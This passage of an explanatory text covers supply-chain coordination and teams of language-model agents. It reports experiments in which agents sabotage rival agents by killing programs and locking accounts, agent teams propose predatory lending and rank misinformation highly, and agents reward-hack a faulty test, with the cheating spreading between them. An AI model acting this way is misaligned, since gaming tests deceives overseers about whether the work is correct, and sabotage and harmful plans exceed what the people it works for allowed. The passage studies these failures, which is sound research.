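If each order has a fixed cost, buyers order in batches. Five shops that each sell 10 cases a day might each order 50 once a week. If they all order on Monday, the supplier must provide 250 cases that day and none for the rest of the week. Lee and colleagues report that some manufacturers receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week. Finally, if prices vary, buyers stock up at low prices and then order little until their stock runs down.

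All four causes can arise among fully rational members, but a shared goal would remove two of them. Retailers who cared only about the chain's total cost would have no reason to exaggerate their orders in a shortage, or to stock up because another member had temporarily cut its price. They might still order in batches, since sending out half-empty trucks costs money, but they could agree to order on different days. The forecasting problem would remain, because a wholesaler still could not tell how much of an order of 16 is lasting demand.

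It is also the only one of the four that can operate in the beer game, where each supplier has one buyer, orders have no fixed cost and there are no prices. (Real firms may also add the double markup that arises between divisions.) Lee and colleagues therefore suggested that Sterman's players might have been partly rational. The players did not know the pattern of demand, so they had good reason to treat a large order as a sign of more to come. But Lee and colleagues agreed, from their own experience with the game, that players also neglect beer they have ordered but not yet received.

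If players misjudge the system, companies should train them, but if rational members are responding to poor information and badly designed contracts, companies should change the information and contracts instead.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested the rational explanation by telling every player how likely each level of customer demand was. Players could then learn nothing new about future demand from a large order, but the bullwhip effect persisted, so rational forecasting cannot be the whole explanation. Players may also be unsure what their partners will do, and an experiment published in 2014 found that this uncertainty can make the swings in orders larger.

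### Remedies tried with people

**Shared data.** In the example above, letting everyone see customer demand cut the factory's output from 328 to 40. Experiments with people, who still have to work out how to use the shared data, have given less consistent results. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, found that sharing the retailer's sales data helped only under some patterns of customer demand. Croson and Donohue found that sharing data on every member's inventory reduced the swings. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, report that when other researchers repeated that experiment at two universities in 2023, the reduction was statistically significant at Wisconsin–Madison but not at Texas–Dallas.

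**Shorter delays.** Steckel and colleagues found that faster ordering and delivery improved results, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' formula. Shorter delays also help players who neglect the beer on order, because less beer is on order at any time. If delivery took one week, the player who was 12 cases short would receive 12 cases instead of 36.

**Central ordering.** Lee and colleagues point out that members with the same data may still forecast differently, so they propose that one member forecast and order for the others. Procter & Gamble, for example, managed the stock of its diapers at Walmart. They support the proposal with inventory theory and the method's growing popularity, which are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Central ordering also requires the other firms to give up control of their orders, which is a larger concession than sharing private data.

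**Training.** Fu and Gonzalez, of Carnegie Mellon University, found that players improved significantly with repeated practice. *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect* (Wu and Katok, 2005) found that training improved individuals' understanding but did not improve the chain's performance unless the members could communicate. Swings in orders fell significantly when players first gained hands-on experience and then worked out a strategy together. A player who has learned to order steadily still has to respond to partners who may not have learned to, and a joint strategy lets each player know what to expect from the others.

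### Language models in the four positions

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the human players with language models. A separate copy of a model played each position. Each copy saw its own stock, backlog, deliveries and incoming orders, and replied with the number of cases to order. The game used the same cost and delay settings as games played by students at Georgia Tech, where eleven teams had an average cost of $3,207 over 20 weeks.

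| Model in all four positions | No help | Sees current customer demand | Has a spending limit | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | $4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | $1,608 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | $1,235 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $678 | $708 | $652 |

Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's cost without help was 33 percent below the human average, but four student teams with very high costs raised that average. The median team's cost was $1,735, and seven of the eleven teams did better than GPT-5 mini's average. Only one team did better than the Qwen model, which Long and colleagues call Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their list of costs. Both are very small models, so success at this game doesn't depend only on a model's size.

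An additional agent that could see the whole chain supplied the data on customer demand. Long and colleagues call it an orchestrator, but it only passed on information, so the experiment did not test central ordering. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of how it varied cut GPT-4o mini's cost to $2,171, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with only the current week's demand. Data on stocks and on beer in transit helped little and often made the swings worse.

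The spending limit stopped a member that had run out of beer from placing an enormous order. It worked at least as well as shared data for every model except Qwen. But someone has to set the limit. In a later experiment, Long and colleagues set it at twice total customer demand, which a real company would have to forecast.

Jiang and colleagues did find a clear benefit from sharing data on stocks and backlogs. They ran 20-week games in which customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8, and compared two ordinary models with two that reason at length before answering.

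| Model in all four positions | Cost without shared data | Cost with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 567 | 412 |

Part of this benefit may have come from the instructions, because models with shared data were also told to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told only to minimize cost. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2025) reports that sharing information among only some members can help about as much as sharing it among all of them.

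### Why better reasoning was not enough

Reasoning models lowered costs in both studies, but they did not remove the bullwhip effect. In Jiang and colleagues' games without shared data, the variance of orders grew along the chain by 74 to 82 percent, about the same for reasoning models as for ordinary ones. All the models gave too little weight to beer on order, as Sterman's players had. A simple fixed rule based on average recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Jiang and colleagues considered the lack of an effect a weakness because they wanted to imitate people, but it would be an advantage to a manager.

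When Jiang and colleagues put a reasoning model in charge of only one member (the wholesaler, distributor or factory), that member's own cost fell but the chain's total cost rose. They describe the models as self-interested, but they had designed the game so that each member's goal was to minimize its own cost. Long and colleagues gave ambiguous instructions. They told the retailer to minimize "your total supply chain costs" but then listed only the costs of its own position. Neither study therefore repeats Sterman's test of a clearly shared goal.

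The models were also inconsistent. Over 30 identical 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst game. Orders varied from game to game even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, and the variation increased from the retailer to the factory. Under the earlier ordering rule, for example, if the retailer orders 9 cases instead of 8 one week for no reason, the wholesaler orders 11, the distributor orders 17 and the factory brews 35. Long and colleagues sampled the model 10 or 100 times for each order and used the most common answer, but the results were no more consistent. If a model tends to overreact to a backlog, most of its answers will overreact too.

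Training worked much better. Long and colleagues trained one Qwen model on the experience of all four positions in simulated games, then gave each position a copy. The copies could not communicate and saw only local information, but the average cost over 25 weeks fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the worst of 30 games fell from $2,847 to $1,353. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

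Long and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from costs across the whole chain. But in the version that worked best, they judged each order by the later costs of the position that placed it. So the gain seems to have come from training a single model on all four positions' experience, not from rewarding each member for the team's result. Shared training may have helped because each copy of the model then had partners that ordered steadily by the same policy, as the members of Sterman's simulated team did.

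Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may order more steadily. But a better model acting as the wholesaler would still not be told why the retailer ordered 16 cases.

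## Teams of language-model agents that divide a task

The language models in the beer game filled four positions that people had designed. In many newer systems, a model also decides how to divide the work. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and use the results to choose its next step. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, gives each part to a subagent, and combines their results.

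### What each agent sees

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents for questions such as how a merger will affect a company. An orchestrator sends one subagent to study news and regulation, another to read the company's official filings, and a third to assess the effect on operations.

Each subagent starts from its instructions and builds up a record of its own searches and results. It cannot see the other subagents' records, and in the simplest arrangement it can message only the orchestrator. Its report must be much shorter than its record, so it leaves out most of what it has read. The orchestrator compares the reports, may overrule one or ask for another round of work, and then writes the answer.

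The orchestrator therefore acts as headquarters, and each subagent ends up with private information. Unlike a division manager, a subagent has no bonus to protect or staff to pay for, and its criterion comes mostly from its training and the wording of its assignment. If the orchestrator asks for a way to cut costs without mentioning safety, the subagent may look for the cheapest plan, even though the user also cares about safety.

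### Which tasks gain from a team

The final version of *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems.

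Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, several agents worked separately and the system combined their answers without checking them. In the second, an orchestrator directed subagents. In the third, agents talked to each other as equals. In the fourth, they talked to each other and an orchestrator also directed them. Every structure had the same prompts, tools and total computing, so the agents in a team had to share the amount that a single agent had to itself.

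| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Separate agents | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
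| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Agents that discussed the task as equals had slightly higher average success rates than a single agent on web research (35 percent) and office tasks (66 percent).

Financial analysis gained the most because its parts are nearly independent. One subagent's findings in the filings rarely change what another should look for in the news, so the value of the answer is close to the sum of their separate contributions. The subagents also covered more sources than a single agent, which had to search them one after another.

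In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks to the crafting grid and makes the wall. A team's orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between agents used much of the team's computing budget. Across the experiment, teams with an orchestrator took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, so on the same budget they had about a quarter as much computing for each turn.

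An orchestrator can also catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiply about 17-fold among separate agents and about fourfold under an orchestrator. These figures measure extra work in the agents' records. Failure rates differed much less, at 63 percent of tasks for separate agents, 54 percent for teams with an orchestrator and 53 percent for single agents.

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent completed more than about 45 percent of the tasks, adding agents usually brought no gain. Kim and colleagues tested this rule on two benchmarks, and it was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But a score below 45 percent does not guarantee that an orchestrator will help. In the table, an orchestrator added nothing to web research and made command-line work worse.

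The experiment measured the system objective directly, as success on the task. All the agents in a team shared that objective, so conflicting criteria cannot explain why teams did worse than a single agent. They did worse mainly because they divided work that was easier to do in one piece. Outside such an experiment, people often give a team more computing than they would give one agent, so a team may be worth using even on tasks where it did worse here.

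### Mistakes, lost information and conflicting aims

Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley identified 14 ways teams of language models fail. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, these fall into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and failure to verify results.

Many of these failures are not suboptimization, which requires parts that do well by their own tests. An agent that makes an arithmetic mistake fails its own test. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the rate of numerical errors was 18 percent in teams with an orchestrator and 21 to 24 percent in the baseline. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who should do what, was 1.8 percent, but it rose to 12 percent when subagents under an orchestrator could also message each other.

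When every part of a system passes its own test but the whole fails, the remedy depends on the cause. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's Claude models that help distinguish the causes.

**Conflicting aims.** Researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each agent soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents killed each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Of 120 runs with the Mythos 5 model, 98 percent ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

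This is a pure case of suboptimization, but it began with poorly specified assignments. No combination of choices could satisfy all three, so the agents could at best stop and ask a person to decide. The researchers recorded how each conflict ended but did not define an objective for the three agents together, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that a truce is best for the group.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity. They sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The number of accepted jobs directly measures how well the agents did as a group. The workshops that shared a press had the same problem, but their press still ran for its full ten hours.

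A team of agents can make a worse choice when each agent has only some of the facts. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows a different strength of candidate B. Each agent prefers A because it knows three strengths of A and only one of B, although B has four. In Anthropic's tests of this kind, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of four, with the facts divided among them, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time with Mythos 5 and only 17 to 36 percent of the time with the other models.

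These agents had the same goal, and the researchers measured how often the group achieved it, so new criteria or charges would not have helped. Each agent needed to share the information that only it had, and the others needed to seriously consider it even when most of them already agreed on A.

A team can also fail because its members are not good enough at the task. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, and every team's game was bad. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference, and Anthropic attributes the bad games to the models' poor taste. Some models learned to avoid conflicts over code, but mainly by having each agent keep to its own files.

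### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

A team can divide a very large task if it can state exactly what each part must deliver. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic, this took 11 days, 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

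Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements. Links in the tree show which statements each proof relies on, so an agent can find an unproved statement and work on it while other agents work elsewhere.

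A much smaller theorem shows why the pieces fit together. The square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is

4k(k + 1) + 1.

One agent can assume the lemma that k(k + 1) is always even and use it to finish the proof, because four times an even number is a multiple of 8. Another agent can prove the lemma by noting that either k or k + 1 must be even. Neither agent has to see the other's proof, and if Lean accepts both, the theorem is true.

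In the earlier example of a new production line and an advertising campaign, coordination failed because neither manager knew what the other would do. The two agents here depend on each other just as much, since neither proof is useful without the other. But the lemma fixes in advance what one agent will supply and what the other may rely on. An agent whose proof passes Lean's check has therefore contributed exactly what the rest of the proof needs.

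Suppose someone states the lemma wrongly, as "k(k + 1) is always a multiple of 4". An agent can correctly derive from this that every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16, which is false for 3² = 9. Lean accepts the derivation because the conclusion follows from the lemma. But nobody can prove the lemma, which fails when k is 1, so the proof stays incomplete. The mistake wastes the agents' work without producing a false theorem. A lemma can also be true but too weak. An agent could easily prove that k(k + 1) is never negative, but that would not help the agent that needs k(k + 1) to be even.

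Because a false statement can waste a lot of work, the Claude agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline of the errors they caught. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at about 10:10 a.m., and by 12:54 p.m. they had corrected it and proved everything in that branch. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had built on the lemma.

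Checking each proof separately can still miss circular reasoning. If the proof of lemma A relies on lemma B, and the proof of B relies on A, both can pass although neither lemma has been proved. The platform checked statements one at a time, so the final test recompiled the entire proof to make sure it contained no such circles. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the standard one, since Lean would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

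Lean measured the system objective exactly, because it either accepts the theorem or does not. But Anthropic did not report a single agent attempting the same proof with the same amount of computing, so nobody knows how much the division of labour added. The special platform may not be essential, since *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents running a newer model that reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a formalization during that model's testing took 30 hours.

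### More profitable and less ethical

No program can check a business plan the way Lean checks a proof, and an orchestrator cannot list everything that would make a plan unacceptable. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks of this kind to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles. Each task created a conflict between a business goal and an ethical one.

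In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consulting firm. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The researchers based these tasks on real penalties and settlements. In one, a bank wants to raise its profits from lending. The lender Countrywide Financial had tried to do this with discriminatory loans, and paid a $335 million settlement over them. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software project among programmers, who approved each other's work. One program had to recommend news articles, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

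Seven language models graded the consulting proposals from 1 to 7. They judged business value by criteria from consulting competitions, such as originality and cost savings, and ethics by eight principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. For the software tasks, the researchers instead ran the programs and measured article views, the share of misinformation, treatment costs and missed cases of sepsis. They then converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

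The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In the lending task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed clearer fees and financial education instead. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed finding customers in poor postcodes, selling them loans they would have to keep refinancing, and using paperwork to defend the plan against regulators. The team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

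In one run of the news task, the team's documentation listed limiting misinformation as a goal, but its code ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent for a single agent, and the team's list had 4.1 million views, compared with the single agent's 2.7 million. The agent that wrote the code called the ranking a "priority score", which would make sense for a list of articles to investigate, so it may have misunderstood what the list was for. If so, the failure came from lost information rather than from any agent preferring views to accuracy.

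Shen and colleagues looked for causes in the agents' messages and found that agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, contributed to harmful plans without considering the ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agents willing to go along finished the proposal. Other agents added a warning to a bad idea instead of rejecting it. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own work.

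These explanations fit McKean's warning that a lower-level criterion rarely captures everything the higher level wants. But the researchers drew them from reading transcripts, and did not remove one cause at a time to see how much the gap would shrink. They also tried 90 consulting teams with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and found that structure made little difference.

Refusals explain only part of the gap. A refusal earns a high ethics score and a low business score, and single agents refused more often. When the researchers left refusals out of the consulting results for Opus 4.1, the ethics gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. They also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing the source of each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethics rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. But only one person rated each proposal,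 and none of the raters was an expert in ethics.

The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team, and teams of GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The researchers chose tasks that would create a conflict, so the results do not show how often teams behave this way in ordinary work.

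The study measured business value and ethics separately rather than as one system objective, so whether a team did worse overall depends on how much ethics counts. Shen and colleagues treated the constitution as a minimum standard. In the news task, the client itself required less than 5 percent misinformation. Neither program in the example met that requirement, so the team's higher business score leaves out part of what the client asked for.

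### Cheating that spreads

The agents in these teams often failed to correct another agent's bad work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents also copy bad work. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty and would fail correct code. An agent could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

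Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' code, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence, and agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it. The sentence had in effect given the agents a new criterion, and being in a team made no difference by itself.

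Ninety-four percent of agents cheated after seeing in the record that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. The effect varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An accepted cheat might spread because it shows agents that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that seeing the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat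 in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat can therefore still spread, because teammates can read the code.

The cheating partly carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so switching agents removed most of the effect.

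Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. The cheats were not labelled as having passed. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

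Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In the networks, they held it to 12 percent after three rounds. In a smaller experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings had much less effect once the record showed that a cheat had passed; 82 percent of agents then cheated despite being warned.

Vaid measured how often agents broke the rule, but not how much the cheating would harm the user of a finished program. We can reasonably assume it would do some harm, because code that passes a faulty test must give a wrong answer in at least that case. It is less certain how often cheating starts in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

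### Probabilities that do not add up

Agents can also follow every rule and still produce a combined answer that cannot be right. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), a system had to predict which part of the AI industry would have the largest stock-market launch by a US start-up in 2026: infrastructure, model developers, applications or everything else. A different specialist agent estimated the probability of each, without knowing that the others were covering the rest. The four probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

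Each specialist's answer was consistent on its own, since a single yes-or-no question requires only a probability between 0 and 1, but the four probabilities add up to 2.5 instead of 1. Someone who trusted them would pay $2.50 for four tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, and would lose $1.50 whatever happened. The specialists were in effect dividing a scarce resource, a total probability of 1, just as the two workshops had to divide ten hours on the press.

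Kotawala proved that consistent parts guarantee a consistent whole only if no rule connects one part's answers to another's. Similarly, headquarters can let each unit choose for itself when the units share no common limit. Kotawala measured inconsistency as the distance from the agents' answers to the nearest consistent set. In the example, the total is 1.50 too high, so the nearest consistent answers are about 0.375 lower for each of the four specialists, and the distance is 1.50/√4, or 0.75.

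In a larger test, Kotawala divided 1,876 groups of related questions among four language models. Depending on how the questions were related, between 33 and 94 percent of the groups had inconsistent answers. Inconsistency was most common when the questions divided all possible outcomes among them, as in the stock-market example.

The study measured inconsistency directly and also measured one of its harmful effects, using 1,770 bets with known outcomes. Under one rule for dividing up the money, correcting the probabilities improved a bettor's result by 0.115 per bet on a logarithmic scale. The improvement fell to 0.006 for bettors who made the probabilities consistent themselves before betting. So inconsistency mainly harms users who rely on the agents' probabilities without first making them consistent.

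Correcting the figures by calculation always makes them consistent, but it doesn't show which specialist was wrong, and someone has to tell the system how the questions are related. Kotawala tried three remedies that relied on the language models: letting them look up information, telling them that their questions belonged to a set, and asking another model to combine the answers. Each either failed or made matters worse. A more reliable remedy is to have every model answer every question consistently and then average the answers. If each model's probabilities add up to 1, so do the averages. But with four models this takes four times as many answers, which is the extra work that using specialists was meant to avoid.

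## Applying internal prices, budgets and shared rewards to AI subagents

Companies use bonuses, transfer prices and budgets to get their divisions to make choices that serve the whole company. Developers can apply the same tools to AI subagents. They can also train a subagent by reinforcement learning, which gives it a score, or reward, after each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward works like a division manager's bonus, and a badly chosen one can likewise lead the subagent to improve its own score at the expense of the team's result.

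### Rewards for what an agent adds

Suppose an orchestrator sends out two research agents, and each can read only one source. A company's annual report is worth 10 to the final answer and a news article is worth 6, but a source counts only once even if both agents read it. If each agent's reward is the full value of what it reads, both will learn to read the annual report, because its reward is higher whatever the other agent does. The team then gets 10, instead of the 16 it would get if the agents read different sources.

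An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent. If both agents read the annual report, each earns 10 − 10 = 0, because the team would have had the report anyway. If one switches to the article, the team's result rises to 16 and that agent's reward rises to 16 − 10 = 6.

The table shows what an agent earns under four kinds of reward if the other agent is reading the annual report.

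| Reward | If it reads the annual report | If it reads the article |
|---|---|---|
| Full value of what it reads | 10 | 6 |
| Equal share of each source's value | 5 | 6 |
| The team's whole result | 10 | 16 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 6 |

Sharing each source's value works here only because the article is worth more than 5. If it were worth 4, both agents would stay with the annual report and the team would lose the article's 4.

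In general, let F(x) be the team's result when the agents make the choices x, and let F(x₋ᵢ) be the result without agent i. The difference reward of agent i is

Dᵢ = F(x) − F(x₋ᵢ).

The subtracted amount does not depend on what agent i does, so if only agent i changes its choice, Dᵢ and F change by the same amount. An agent therefore cannot raise its reward by lowering the team's result. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that this holds for any reward that subtracts from F an amount unaffected by the agent's own choice.

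Rewarding every agent with the team's whole result also passes this test, since it subtracts nothing. But in a large team, this reward makes it hard for an agent to see the effect of its own choices. Suppose 100 agents each add an amount that varies independently between attempts with a standard deviation of 5. The total then has a standard deviation of 50, which easily hides a gain of 6 from one agent's better choice. If the contributions add up, an agent's difference reward varies only with its own contribution, so the agent would need about 100 times as many attempts to learn as much from the team's result.

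Agents trained on difference rewards can still fail to coordinate. If two agents are both reading the annual report and each learns that switching earns a reward of 6, they may both switch, and the team then gets only 6. Agents may also fail to start a project that needs two of them to act together. In the earlier example of a new production line and an advertising campaign, a manager who acts alone gets a reward of −30 or −20, so neither has a reason to move first, although the firm would gain 50 if both acted. If both do act, their difference rewards are 70 and 80, which add up to three times the firm's gain. A company could not pay that out in cash, but it can be used to train AI agents because nobody has to pay out a training reward.

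The Groves scheme for dividing capital has the same structure as a difference reward. In Groves and Loeb's version, division A scored 20 for winning the machine, which was the firm's result with A (70) minus its result without A (50). But a Groves scheme calculates scores from the divisions' reports and is designed to make those reports honest, while a difference reward is calculated from a measured result.

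David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards for large groups of learning programs. They called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, applied it to routers, which choose paths for data across a network. They illustrated the problem with six drivers who travel between two towns by two equally busy routes, with a delay of 83 each. A new road then links the routes. The first driver to use it shortens their own delay by 2 but adds a total of 28 to the other five drivers' delays. If all six keep choosing the fastest route for themselves, each ends up with a delay of 92. A difference reward would count the added 28 against the first driver, so nobody would take the new road.

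In Wolpert and Tumer's simulated networks, the cost per packet of data was up to 32 percent higher when each router minimized the cost of its own packets than when it learned from an estimated difference reward, even though the selfish routers had exact information about traffic and the others did not. Wolpert and Tumer calculated the reward by setting a router's contribution to zero in the formula for total cost and leaving everything else unchanged. Ignoring how the other routers would have behaved without that router kept the calculation simple but made it an approximation.

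### Assigning credit inside a team of language models

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train subagents to work as a team instead of writing their roles by hand. Such training requires credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent or message contributed to the result. Little of the research on credit assignment so far concerns teams. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers, of which six are about multiple agents.

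In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents on mathematics problems. A Thinker wrote out its reasoning, and a Solver read it and gave the answer. If both receive the same reward for a correct answer, training reinforces the Thinker's message even when the Solver would have succeeded without it. Li and colleagues therefore had the Solver also answer alone, and rewarded the Thinker for the difference between the team's result and the Solver's solo result. The same method could not be used for the Solver, because the team gives no answer without it, so its reward combined the team's result with its solo result.

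The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Model | Before training | Shared reward | Difference reward for the Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

The difference reward's gains over a shared reward are small and did not appear on every test. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it raised Llama's score from 25 to 35 percent but lowered the larger Qwen2.5 model's score from 57.5 to 45 percent. Another model, trained with a different algorithm, did worse on MATH500 with the difference reward than with the shared one. The difference reward also required the Solver to answer twice, and some of the gains might have come from this extra computation.

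Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to measuring an agent's contribution by removing the agent. The agents after it then receive an empty message, which they would rarely see in normal work, and the comparison measures the value of having the agent at all instead of the value of what it wrote. Chen and colleagues instead return the team to the moment before the message, replace the message with an alternative from the same agent, and let the rest of the team finish the task several times.

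Suppose an agent writes two plans for the same problem, and a second agent tries each plan four times. If one plan leads to three correct answers and the other to one, the plans average 0.75 and 0.25 and receive credits of +0.5 and −0.5. This takes ten messages (two plans and eight solutions), whereas eight separate runs of the whole team would take sixteen.

A two-agent team trained with these credits reached 82.8 percent on MATH500. A 2025 method that gives every message in a run the same score reached 74.5 percent, and a method that trains a second network to predict each decision's value reached 69.3 percent. On GSM8K, an easier set of problems, the same-score method did as well as the new one. Answers in these tests were limited to 512 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Chen and colleagues trained only one model by each method.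 The new method raised the average over four tests by 2.3 points, and the prediction method raised it by 1.2.

Reruns give a weak signal in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of each team's opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a team of two and 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the opening message made almost no difference to the final answer. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) proposes sharpening such comparisons by holding the later random events fixed, so that two reruns differ only because of the choice under study. This works if the agents' tools are deterministic or somebody has stored the tools' outputs.

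### Prices and budgets for computing

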